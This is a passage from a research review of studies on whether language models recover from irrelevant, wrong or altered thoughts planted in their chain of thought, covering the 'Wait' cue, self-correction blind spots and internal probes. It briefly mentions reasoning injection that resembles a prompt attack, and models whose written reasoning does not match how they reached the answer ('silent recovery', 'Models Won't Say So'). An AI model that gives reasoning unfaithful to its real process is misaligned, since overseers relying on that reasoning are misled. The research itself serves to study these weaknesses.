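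Without injection, every R1-Distill model answered more than 70% of questions correctly on average across the five test sets. All four kinds of injected thought lowered accuracy, and the largest losses came from irrelevant thoughts, incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting thoughts. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy, which would take a model from 80% to about 6%.

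To see what was going wrong, Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model after short irrelevant thoughts.

| What the model did | Cases |
|---|---|
| **Successes** | |
| Realised during its reasoning that it was on the wrong question | 16 |
| Returned to the right question only in the response after its reasoning | 9 |
| Reached the right answer by chance | 5 |
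| **Failures** | |
| Carried on with the irrelevant line of thought | 28 |
| Returned to the right question but made a mistake | 2 |

In 29 of the 30 failures, the model re-evaluated its reasoning at least once, but it only checked steps within the irrelevant line of thought. In one case, the 7-billion-parameter model was asked to solve √(3*x* − 5) = 2, but the injected thought was about simplifying √242. The model simplified it to 11√2, correctly verified that squaring this gives 242, and ended its reasoning with 11√2 as the answer. People who keep a tempting wrong answer tend to show signs of sensing a conflict, but this chain of thought contains no such sign.

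Yang and colleagues tried two ways of prompting the models to reconsider. An instruction to look for mistakes in earlier thoughts and re-evaluate them changed accuracy by between −0.05 and +0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ending the injected thought with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, and by 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. Even with this cue, accuracy after incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts was at most about half what it was without an injected thought.

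The cue may have helped most with those thoughts because they end with a final answer. A model is likely to stop after a finished solution, and "wait" prompts it to reconsider. The cue helped less with irrelevant thoughts, possibly because it doesn't direct the model to compare its reasoning with the original question. Rechecking the simplification of √242, for example, still gives 11√2 and doesn't show that the calculation is irrelevant.

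### Noticing when asked and noticing unprompted

The large models recognised nearly all irrelevant thoughts when asked, yet often failed to recover from them. Fixing the fault was probably not the difficulty, because a model on the wrong question only has to start again on the right one, and these models could answer most of the questions from scratch. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the failures. In 28 of them, the model apparently never noticed that it was on the wrong question, and in the other two it returned to the right question but got it wrong.

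The experiment is therefore better evidence of a gap between noticing when asked and noticing unprompted than of a gap between noticing and fixing. In the identification test, Yang and colleagues also told the models what to look for by asking whether the text had solved "the given question or a different question". They gave no such cue in the injection test, where even the instruction to re-evaluate mentioned only possible mistakes. An instruction to check that the reasoning was about the right question might have worked better, but they did not test one.

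The identification scores for short thoughts are also hard to interpret. A thought that only restates a question and outlines a plan hasn't solved anything, so a model could answer "no" without noticing that it was the wrong question. As in Li's detection test, a model that rejected every text would also have scored 100%. Yang and colleagues did test the models on correct thoughts, but with the wording they used for incorrect ones, so the false alarm rate for the question about irrelevant thoughts is unknown. Still, a large model is unlikely to confuse photosynthesis with a polynomial, so the near-perfect scores are probably roughly right.

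Of the four kinds of injected thought, incorrect thoughts are the closest to a real reasoning mistake, but the results for them do not show a gap between recognising a mistake and recovering from it. The models often failed to recognise the mistake even when asked about it directly, so they may have failed to recover because they did not notice it. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their injected thoughts are not natural errors, since a model would be unlikely to drift from a polynomial to photosynthesis on its own.

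### Larger models and short distractions

Larger models were better at recognising irrelevant thoughts but worse at recovering from short ones. After a short irrelevant thought, the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. In the other two families, larger models did no better or did worse. The effect was weaker with longer thoughts, and full-length irrelevant thoughts hurt models of all sizes about equally. In a separate safety test, the smallest model in each family was the least likely to be distracted by a harmful request in its reasoning.

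Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' *attention*, which is how much a model draws on each part of the earlier text as it writes the next word. They compared the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models on 66 MATH-500 problems with short irrelevant thoughts. The smaller model recovered on 63 and the larger one on 17. Whenever either model recovered, its attention to the user's question rose sharply, either during its reasoning or at the start of its response. The larger model showed no such rise in 38 of its 49 failures.

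In 41 of the 52 cases where the smaller model recovered during its reasoning, the rise began before the model mentioned a mistake. This suggests that the model had started to return to the question before it wrote "wait". But the analysis does not show that attention caused the recovery, since a model that has already changed course will draw more on the question. The 66 problems exclude any that neither model solved within 3,000 tokens, so 63 out of 66 is not the smaller model's overall recovery rate.

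A follow-up study suggests that training matters as well as size. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested 15 models on problems the models could solve. They cut off a model's chain of thought partway through, inserted the opening of its reasoning about a different problem, and let the model continue. The table shows how often six of the models still reached the right answer on problems that all the models had reliably solved without the distraction.

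| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 98.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 71.8% | 46.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen, 1.5 billion | 60.6% | 40.6% |
| R1-Distill Qwen, 7 billion | 73.5% | 54.5% |
| R1-Distill Qwen, 32 billion | 69.8% | 40.7% |

Among these Qwen3 models, recovery fell steadily with size, but among the R1-Distill models the middle-sized one recovered best. Skill at mathematics did not predict recovery either. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on the mathematics tests but recovered only 33.4% of the time.

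To isolate the effect of training, Li and Goyal trained small models only on correct solutions from three teacher models. Those trained on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions recovered less often than the others, although they did about as well on ordinary problems. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery scores by 15.3–28.9%, enough to close the gap. Li and Goyal suggest that reinforcement learning helps because it exposes a model to its own failed attempts and rewards it for recovering.

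The distraction did the most damage at the very start of the chain of thought, where Yang and colleagues had put theirs, so their losses are probably close to the worst case. Models usually begin by restating the question. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the model's own reasoning and put the distraction after it, average recovery rose above 83.5% for all but two of the models. The restatement added no new information but gave the model a reminder of the question within its own reasoning.

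### The same error as the user's or the model's own

A model that can correct an error in someone else's text may leave the same error alone in its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, July 2025) measured this in 14 openly available models that either were not reasoning models or had their reasoning mode turned off. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response. For example, when the user's message gave the answer to 1 + 1 as 3, the model explained that the answer was 2, but when its own response gave the answer as 3, it ended the response without correcting the error.

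Tsui used three sets of errors:

- 286 wrong answers to trivial questions like this one
- 1,313 GSM8K solutions to which GPT-4.1 had added a mistake
- 448 solutions to harder mathematics problems with mistakes that a language model had really made

The measure of the gap is the *self-correction blind spot*:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's).

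If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's but 20% when it is the model's own, its blind spot is 75%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%.

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own response. This cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though mostly less.

| Average accuracy | Trivial questions | GSM8K | Harder mathematics |
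|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the model's response | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

Results varied widely between the models behind these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own response, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%. Tsui also found blind spots of 52.5% in Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4, both closed models.

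The same models could fix the same errors in a user's message, so lack of knowledge cannot explain most of these failures. Tsui mainly measured whether the final answer was right, so the comparison does not show whether the models failed to notice their errors or noticed them and did nothing. But 1 + 1 = 3 is easy to fix, so a failure to check seems more likely.

The two conditions differ in where the error appears as well as in who made it. A model has to reply to a user's message, and a wrong claim there invites a correction. When its own response already contains an answer, the response looks finished and the model can stop. Tsui accepts that the design cannot separate authorship from position in the conversation, and limits the conclusion to the "conversational role" of the text.

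*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested other ways of drawing a model's attention to an error. Models flagged more errors when a claim was presented as someone else's than when they were told to distrust themselves or when the claim was repeated within their reasoning. The samples were small (30 cases per setting). Relabelling a claim may make a model more likely to correct it, but only if someone has already found the suspect claim.

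The blind spot also explains much less about natural mistakes. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors as if the user had made them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of mistakes that a model could have caught in its own response. But the models left the rest uncorrected even when they appeared to be the user's, perhaps because the models did not know the right answer. Wu and colleagues similarly found that their models detected most artificial errors but few natural ones.

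Tsui inserted the errors used to measure the 64.5% figure, so the models had not written them. The blind spot therefore does not show that writing an error makes a model less able to detect it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) nevertheless takes this effect as established and looks for a mathematical explanation.

### The explanation from training data

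Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples developers use to train models to answer questions. People who write or rate these examples prefer polished answers, so the examples rarely include a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but", "however" and "hmm" in eight training sets. The typical example contained none in five conventional sets, but 30 and 170 in two large sets of reasoning models' output. Long reasoning has more room for such words, so the counts probably exaggerate the difference.

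A training experiment gives stronger support. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its average blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples came from subjects other than mathematics, so the model had probably not just become better at mathematics. On the altered GSM8K solutions, the share of errors the model corrected in its own response rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

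Part of the reduction comes from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors, which also shrinks the blind spot because it is a ratio. On GSM8K, the model's accuracy with those errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6% after training. If it had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have fallen to 44% instead of 35%. That is still far below the original 97%, so most of the improvement is real.

Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some were slightly better at correcting errors in their own responses than in the user's. Adding "Wait" made some non-reasoning models almost as accurate as reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy on its own errors rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, compared with 90.8% for DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model.

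This result seems to differ from that of Yang and colleagues, whose reasoning models were easily led astray, because the two studies tested different faults. Tsui's tests mostly contained a wrong step or a wrong answer to the right question, and a model that rechecks its steps has a good chance of catching either. An irrelevant thought can be free of wrong steps, so a model could check every line of the photosynthesis reasoning and find nothing to correct.

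### What the word "wait" does

Tsui also looked at how the cue works inside two models. Tsui took the average difference in a model's internal activity between reading an error as the user's and reading it as its own, and used this as a "direction" for conversational role. When Tsui shifted Llama 3.1 8B's activity towards the state for a user's error, the model corrected 25.8% of its own GSM8K errors, up from 1.9%. But adding "Wait" barely moved the activity in this direction, so the word seems to work differently. Tsui suggests that models learn early in training that re-evaluation often follows "Wait".

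Despite the large gains, adding "wait" to every answer could do more harm than good. Tsui tested the word only after errors, and so did not measure how often it would lead a model to spoil a correct answer. For a model that is already right 95% of the time, spoiling about 3% of the right answers would cancel the gain from fixing 60% of the wrong ones. Natural errors are harder to repair, so even fewer spoiled answers would cancel the gain from fixing those. Yang and colleagues also left unnecessary re-evaluation to future work.

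In ordinary reasoning, where a model chooses when to write "wait", the word often adds little. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) prevented models from writing "wait", "alternatively", "hmm" and similar words, and found that they reasoned more efficiently and still performed acceptably. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models rarely changed course spontaneously, and that their answers were generally less accurate when they did. Changing course may not have caused the lower accuracy, because a model may be more likely to change course on a problem it is already getting wrong.

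The word "wait" can also introduce different kinds of behaviour. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability a model gave to an answer as it reasoned, and looked for the point where this jumped. A "wait" before the jump usually extended or reconsidered the reasoning, while one after it usually introduced a check of what the model had already worked out. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found that certain patterns of internal activity just before "wait" made the word more or less likely to appear. Some of these patterns led the model to start again, and others led it to recall a fact, express doubt or double-check a result.

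The word matters more when the reasoning contains a real fault. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* found that short expressions of doubt were central to recovery from disrupted reasoning.

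## 2025 to 2026: recovery from faults placed in a model's own reasoning

Yang and colleagues started models on the wrong line of thought. Other researchers changed only one step of a model's reasoning and reported much better recovery.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. Llama 3.1 405B then altered each opening, for example by moving a decimal point or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The original model finished the solution as part of the same response (a "single utterance"), without being asked to check for mistakes.

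In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, but the altered solution multiplies by 1.5 and gets $15. Llama 3.3 70B then noted that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected the overtime rate to $12.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K, no alteration | GSM8K, own opening altered | GSM8K, another model's opening altered | MATH-500, no alteration | MATH-500, own opening altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
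| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

Only the last two are reasoning models, but Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which are not, still reached the right answer on GSM8K more than 40% of the time. Silver and colleagues conclude that reasoning training strengthens an ability models already have. This ability was weak in the three smallest models, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell to around 10%.

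QwQ 32B Preview did much worse when the opening came from another model. Silver and colleagues found that the model began its usual self-checking only if the opening was in a familiar style. They acknowledge that the alterations may be easier to spot than natural mistakes because a different model made them.

### Seven ways to disturb a chain of thought

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata ran a much larger test on nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 olympiad mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. Every model had already solved all of these problems, so if a model gave a wrong answer after its reasoning was altered, this was unlikely to mean that the problem was too hard.

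They cut each model's correct chain of thought at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length. They then disturbed it in one of seven ways and let the same model continue:

- *Another model's step*: a correct next step from a non-reasoning model.
- *Paraphrase*: the whole chain so far in different words.
- *Random characters*: enough of them to make the latest step unreadable.
- *Wikipedia text*: an unrelated paragraph in place of the latest step.
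- *Wrong step*: a next step meant to sound plausible but be wrong.
- *False fact*: an invented mathematical statement.
- *Unrelated thought*: the opening sentence of a chain of thought about something else.

The model wrote eight continuations from each disturbed chain, for a total of about 2.9 million across the study. The main measure, *majority robustness*, is the share of problems for which at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer. A model can therefore get a perfect score even if up to three of the eight continuations are wrong on each problem.

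Most scores were near perfect for all seven disturbances. The 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered least often, and early disturbances did more damage than late ones. EXAONE-Deep-32B was particularly vulnerable to unrelated thoughts, and QwQ-32B to Wikipedia text. Science and logic problems gave similar results.

One of the mathematics problems asks for a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of it gives a number 12 less than nine times the original, so the answer is 64. When the inserted false fact was a made-up rule about multiplying by 9, a 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model rejected it and returned to the problem's equation. After an inserted Wikipedia passage about slavery, it wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number. After an inserted, unrelated thought about bias in machine learning, it continued with a sentence on facial recognition before noticing that it had gone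 off track.

Von Recum and colleagues also inserted up to five wrong steps into a model's reasoning on the logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own text between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.9% for the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, and from 63.4% to 45.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

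The scores for wrong steps may be somewhat too high, because a model told to write a wrong step does not always write one. The paper's example of a wrong step, for the problem above, writes the three-digit number as 500 plus the original number and sets this equal to 12 less than nine times the original. This step is correct, so a model that accepted it would have nothing to recover from.

Majority robustness also combines different kinds of recovery. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts continuations into three types. Suppose a biology question asks where a cell produces its energy, and the experimenter inserts a claim that the answer is the Golgi apparatus. A model can bypass the claim by reasoning correctly about mitochondria without mentioning it, self-correct by explaining that the claim is wrong, or propagate the claim by accepting it and answering "Golgi apparatus". The first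 two count as recovery. Phan and colleagues also test whether the model ignores its reasoning altogether. They hide the question so that the model has only the faulty reasoning to work from.

### Doubt and paraphrasing

Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each of the 20 sentences after a disturbance suggested that the earlier reasoning was wrong or irrelevant. The classifier agreed closely with four human annotators. In undisturbed reasoning, 15.3% of sentences expressed such doubt. The share rose sharply after a disturbance, most of all after noise or misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt often accompanied recovery, but it was only slightly more common in chains that ended with the right answer, so it does not guarantee recovery.

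One experiment tested whether doubt helps by adding "Wait" after each disturbance on the logic problems. After an unrelated thought at the 10% point, this raised majority robustness by 20.5 percentage points on average. After a wrong step or a false fact at the same point, it added only about one point, but most models already recovered from nearly all of these, so there was little room for improvement.

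Tsui did not measure whether "wait" can do harm, but the same test provides some evidence. After a correct step from another model, adding the word changed robustness by between −0.04 and +0.57 points, depending on the position. So it did not lead models to abandon sound reasoning on these problems. The result might differ for completed answers or harder problems, because these models were still partway through problems they could solve.

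Paraphrasing caused the most consistent fall in accuracy, although it was supposed to preserve the content. It also removed much of the doubt, leaving it in only 6.8% of sentences in the paraphrased chains. The models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of the sentences they added. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that models lose some of their ability to correct themselves when their reasoning no longer contains expressions of doubt.

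Other explanations remain possible. The paraphrase changed everything up to the cut, while the other disturbances changed only one step. GPT-5.1 also classified 7% of the mathematical paraphrases and 8% of the logical ones as not equivalent to the original reasoning, so missing or altered content may explain some of the lost accuracy. But adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised robustness by three points, which suggests that a lack of doubt was at least part of the problem.

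### The cost of recovering

Models often had to write much more to recover. After an inserted Wikipedia passage, reasoning chains were on average more than 200% longer than the originals, not counting the passage itself. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model (665% longer) and Phi-4-reasoning-plus (625%) account for much of this average. The typical increase was about 158%.

Phi-4-reasoning-plus also wrote about 400% more after a correct step, so dealing with a fault cannot explain most of the extra text. In the other models, a wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer. Paraphrasing shortened the reasoning in seven of nine models, in some cases by about 60%, which is consistent with reasoning ending sooner when it contains less doubt.

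### Why the injection studies disagree

Three of the R1-Distill models that von Recum and colleagues tested often failed to recover in Yang and colleagues' study, so the difference in results probably comes from how the experimenters placed the fault.

| Study | Reasoning before the fault | Fault | Only problems the model could solve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | None | Filler, or 10% to 100% of a chain of thought from elsewhere | No |
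| Li and Goyal | None to 80% of the model's own chain | 20% or 40% of a chain about another problem | Yes |
| Silver and colleagues | Part of a 100-token opening | An altered detail | No |
| Von Recum and colleagues | About 10% to 90% of the model's own chain | Usually a single step | Yes |

Von Recum and colleagues criticise Yang and colleagues' design because it uses none of the model's own reasoning, which makes it resemble an attack through the prompt. But which model wrote the text seems to matter little by itself. When Li and Goyal took the distracting text from other models instead of the model under test, recovery changed by less than five percentage points for 14 of the 15 models.

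Von Recum and colleagues also had models continue one another's disturbed chains. QwQ-32B scored between 97.1% and 99.3% whichever of three models had written the earlier reasoning, while the smallest R1-Distill model scored between 65.3% and 67.5%. Scores depended far more on which model continued the chain than on which model started it. The results for paraphrasing and QwQ 32B Preview suggest that style can still matter.

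**How much sound reasoning comes first** is the explanation with the strongest support. Li and Goyal's distractions did the most damage at the very start of the reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, recovered from 21.0% of distractions placed there, 70.5% of those placed after a fifth of its own reasoning, and 90.5% of those placed after three fifths. Keeping the model's own opening paragraph before the distraction raised recovery from 21.0% to 74.5%. Von Recum and colleagues' earliest cut came about 10% of the way through the reasoning, by which point a model has usually restated the question.

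A late fault may also be easy to overcome because the model has already found the answer. A model disturbed at the 90% point may only have to repeat that answer.

The length of a fault affects recovery more in some models than in others. Li and Goyal doubled the distraction from 20% to 40% of a chain of thought. At the same four positions, average recovery across the 15 models fell from about 51% to 47%. Recovery fell from 36% to 22% in the smallest R1-Distill model but did not change in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Neither Li and Goyal nor von Recum and colleagues compared a single sentence with a long passage at the same position, so the full effect of length could be larger.

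**Models recovered more often on problems they could solve reliably.** Qwen3-1.7B's recovery rate rose from 40.9% on problems it had solved once in eight attempts to 91.3% on those it had solved every time. This is partly unavoidable, since a model that returns to a hard problem still has to solve it. But differences in the ability to solve the problems cannot explain most of the disagreement, because Yang and colleagues compared each model with its own accuracy on the same questions, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's 21.0% was measured on problems it always solved.

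Li and Goyal's tests all used reasoning about a different problem, so they don't show how much position and length matter when the reasoning is about the right problem but contains a mistake. The incorrect thoughts that Yang and colleagues used were complete solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Recovering from a complete wrong solution may be much harder than rejecting a single wrong step, but these studies did not compare the two directly.

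Good recovery from a wrong step does not mean that models ignore text in their reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into three models' reasoning that led them to leave out elements they normally included in over 99% of their responses. With the hints, the Qwen models included the expected element less than 15% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 included it in about 26% of cases after an extreme hint and 44% after a plausible one. These results show that inserted text can strongly affect the answer, but the experiment did not test whether models can repair a mistake.

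### Five kinds of altered step

The type of fault also matters. Aravindan and Kejriwal tested 13 models on partial solutions changed in five ways, one of which was to introduce calculation errors, using 100 GSM8K problems for each change. The partial solutions were in the prompt, so the tests did not show how a model continues its own reasoning, but they covered more recent closed models.

The table compares accuracy with the correct partial solution and with the altered one. In the last column, the altered solution kept the correct calculation but included a claim that the problem's author thought the result was something else.

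| Accuracy (%), correct → altered | Calculation error | Change of units | False claim by "the problem author" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 → 22 | 83 → 50 | 86 → 79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 → 39 | 85 → 74 | 95 → 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 61 | 87 → 80 | 90 → 73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 → 73 | 97 → 77 | 97 → 99 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99 → 96 | 100 → 93 | 99 → 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 → 92 | 99 → 91 | 98 → 98 |
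| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 → 99 | 100 → 98 | 99 → 100 |
| Average of all 13 | 96 → 78 | 95 → 86 | 96 → 94 |

Calculation errors lowered accuracy by 56 and 58 percentage points in the two smallest models, but by only a few points in most large ones. Changes of units hurt the small models less than calculation errors did, but larger size also gave less protection against unit changes. Removing steps lowered average accuracy by only about two points, and adding irrelevant steps lowered it by less than half a point.

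The results for units are hard to interpret because the altered steps were not always false. In one problem, David needs 160 minutes to wash some windows, and the altered step converted this to 9,600 seconds. GPT-4o mini answered 9,600, which was marked wrong because the question asked for minutes. In another, the altered step converted three hours to 10,800 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled this incorrect, worked in minutes and got the right answer. The conversion was correct, so the model recovered from an awkward choice of units but wrongly reported an error in the calculation. Aravindan and Kejriwal also warn that many GSM8K questions don't specify the units for the answer.

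A false statement can lead a model to a wrong answer even if the model does not adopt it. In a problem about someone who adds five squats a day, the altered solution correctly reached 45 but included a claim that the author thought 40 + 5 was 4. Ministral 8B did not use the 4, but it reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase itself grew by five, and answered 60.

### Recovery from failures that arise naturally

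Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, studied naturally occurring failures rather than planted ones. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some reasoning ("thinking") models and the rest instruction-tuned. GPT-4o checked each response, with the correct answer provided, for seven kinds of failure, such as an invalid inference or a factual error. The *recovery rate* is the share of responses with at least one failure that still end with the right answer.

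| Test | Recovery rate, thinking models | Recovery rate, instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| VisualPuzzles (visual reasoning) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in 14 fields) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (knowledge questions with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logical reasoning) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

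Thinking models recovered more than twice as often as the other models on the first three tests, but had no advantage on the next two and did worse on LogiQA2. On MathVista and MMMU, they benefited from making fewer errors, with logical failures in 32% to 45% of their responses, compared with 53% to 55% for the other models. On MMLU-Pro, they had more logical failures but recovered from them more often.

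The recovery rate is a broad measure. The seven failures include skipping necessary steps and reaching the right answer by luck, so a lucky guess always counts as a recovery. This especially affects LogiQA2, where instruction-tuned models took shortcuts in 34.2% of responses, compared with 20.3% for thinking models. Nyandwi and colleagues attribute the instruction-tuned models' higher overall accuracy there to shortcuts that worked, so some of these models' recoveries may not have involved any repair.

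Explicit corrections predicted success better than expressions of doubt did. Among responses with a failure, the recovery rate was 39 percentage points higher when the model revised an earlier step. To control for problem difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times and compared responses to the same problem. In thinking mode, responses with a correction were 27 percentage points more accurate than those without one, while accuracy was almost the same whether or not a response expressed uncertainty. This does not prove that the corrections caused the success, since a model may be more likely to revise a step when it can already fix it.

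The result for uncertainty seems to conflict with von Recum and colleagues' finding that doubt helps recovery, but in their tests the doubt came just after a planted fault, in a problem the model could solve. In ordinary reasoning, a model may express uncertainty because it has noticed a mistake to fix, or because it doesn't know how to continue, which gives it nothing to fix.

Even on MATH-500, thinking models recovered in only 40.8% of responses with natural failures, far below the near-perfect scores for planted faults. The comparison is rough because these models were mostly smaller and the problems included some they could not solve. Still, it fits other evidence that models rarely repair the errors they make themselves.

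## 2026: what a model registers at the moment it goes wrong

A model that never mentions a mistake may have missed it, or may have registered it without saying so. Its text and final answer do not always show which. In 2026 several groups therefore studied models' internal activity and the confidence they stated as they worked.

### Reading and changing internal activity

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. A *linear probe* multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability, such as the probability that an answer is wrong. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 3 and 1, and the weights were 0.5 and −1, the total would be 0.5, which converts to a probability of 62%. Researchers choose the weights that best fit hidden states from answers they have already marked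 right or wrong.

If the probe also works on new answers, the hidden states must contain information related to errors. But as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains, a probe doesn't show whether the model uses that information. Researchers can test this with *activation steering*, in which they add a fixed list of numbers, or "direction", to the hidden state while the model writes and see whether its behaviour changes.

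### Recoveries with and without a visible repair

Before these studies, Yee and colleagues had looked for separate mechanisms using only the text. They borrowed dissociation from psychology, looking for changes to the experiment that affected two kinds of recovery differently. They planted wrong numbers in correct solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, and compared "faithful" recoveries with "unfaithful" ones. They also counted a recovery as faithful if the model redid the sum or gave the right value immediately, without mentioning a mistake. They were therefore comparing recoveries that showed a visible repair with those that didn't.

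One experiment varied the size of the error. The planted number was too high by either 1 or 101.

| Share of GSM8K responses | Visible repair, off by 1 | Visible repair, off by 101 | No visible repair, off by 1 | No visible repair, off by 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.7% | 81.1% | 28.4% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.7% | 1.8% | 65.0% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.6% | 7.0% | 29.2% | 72.3% |

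All three models recovered more often from the larger error, but GPT-4's increase came from visible repairs, while the other two models' came mostly from silent recoveries. Typing errors had a similar effect. When Yee and colleagues replaced ten characters in the text before the planted number, Claude 3 Opus's silent recoveries on GSM8K rose from 66% to 97%, while its visible repairs fell from 3% to 1%.

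Recovery also depended on where the error appeared. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, GPT-4 visibly repaired 68% of numbers miscopied from earlier text, 55% of fresh miscalculations, and only 14% of miscalculations that the text had already repeated. Silent recovery, by contrast, was most common for the repeated errors, at 41%.

These differences suggest but do not prove that visible repair and silent recovery have distinct mechanisms. Every response is a visible repair, a silent recovery or a failure, so once nearly all responses recover, one kind of recovery can rise only if the other falls. A single process could also produce both kinds, with something else, such as a habit of writing briefly, determining how much of the repair appears in the text.

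### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Phan and colleagues found that reasoning models often recover silently, reaching the right final answer while the written reasoning stays wrong. They started each model's chain of thought with text that ended just after an arithmetic mistake, like the 3 + 4 = 6 in the egg problem. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model recovered silently in 55% of cases, and the two larger R1 models did so in 74% to 77%. The R1 models corrected the mistake in their written reasoning less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B corrected it there in 42.7% of cases and recovered silently in another 20.1%.

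Phan and colleagues considered two less interesting explanations. The models might have memorised the answers to a public test, or they might ignore the faulty reasoning and solve the problem again. To test for memorisation, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new numbers and settings. To test whether the models ignored the reasoning, the researchers hid the question or made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". They also tried ending the reasoning right after the mistake, and adding "Wait" after it.

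| Silent recovery on GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | R1, 8 billion | R1, 14 billion | R1, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic experiment | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| Rewritten problems | 48.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| Question hidden | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Answer told to build on the reasoning | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |
| Reasoning ended after the mistake | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
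| "Wait" added after the mistake | 3.0% | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.3% |

The rewritten problems make memorisation an unlikely explanation, but the evidence against re-solving is weaker. In the egg problem, the faulty reasoning still contains the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for muffins and the price, so a model can work out the answer from that text without seeing the question. The final answers in the paper's examples also redo every calculation, which a model could do without noticing the mistake in its reasoning.

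Adding "Wait" lowered silent recovery on GSM8K. Phan and colleagues attribute this to models fixing the mistake openly instead. But in the egg problem, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, that doesn't seem right", checked its sums, confirmed the wrong total of $20, and then answered $18.

### When the model makes the mistake itself

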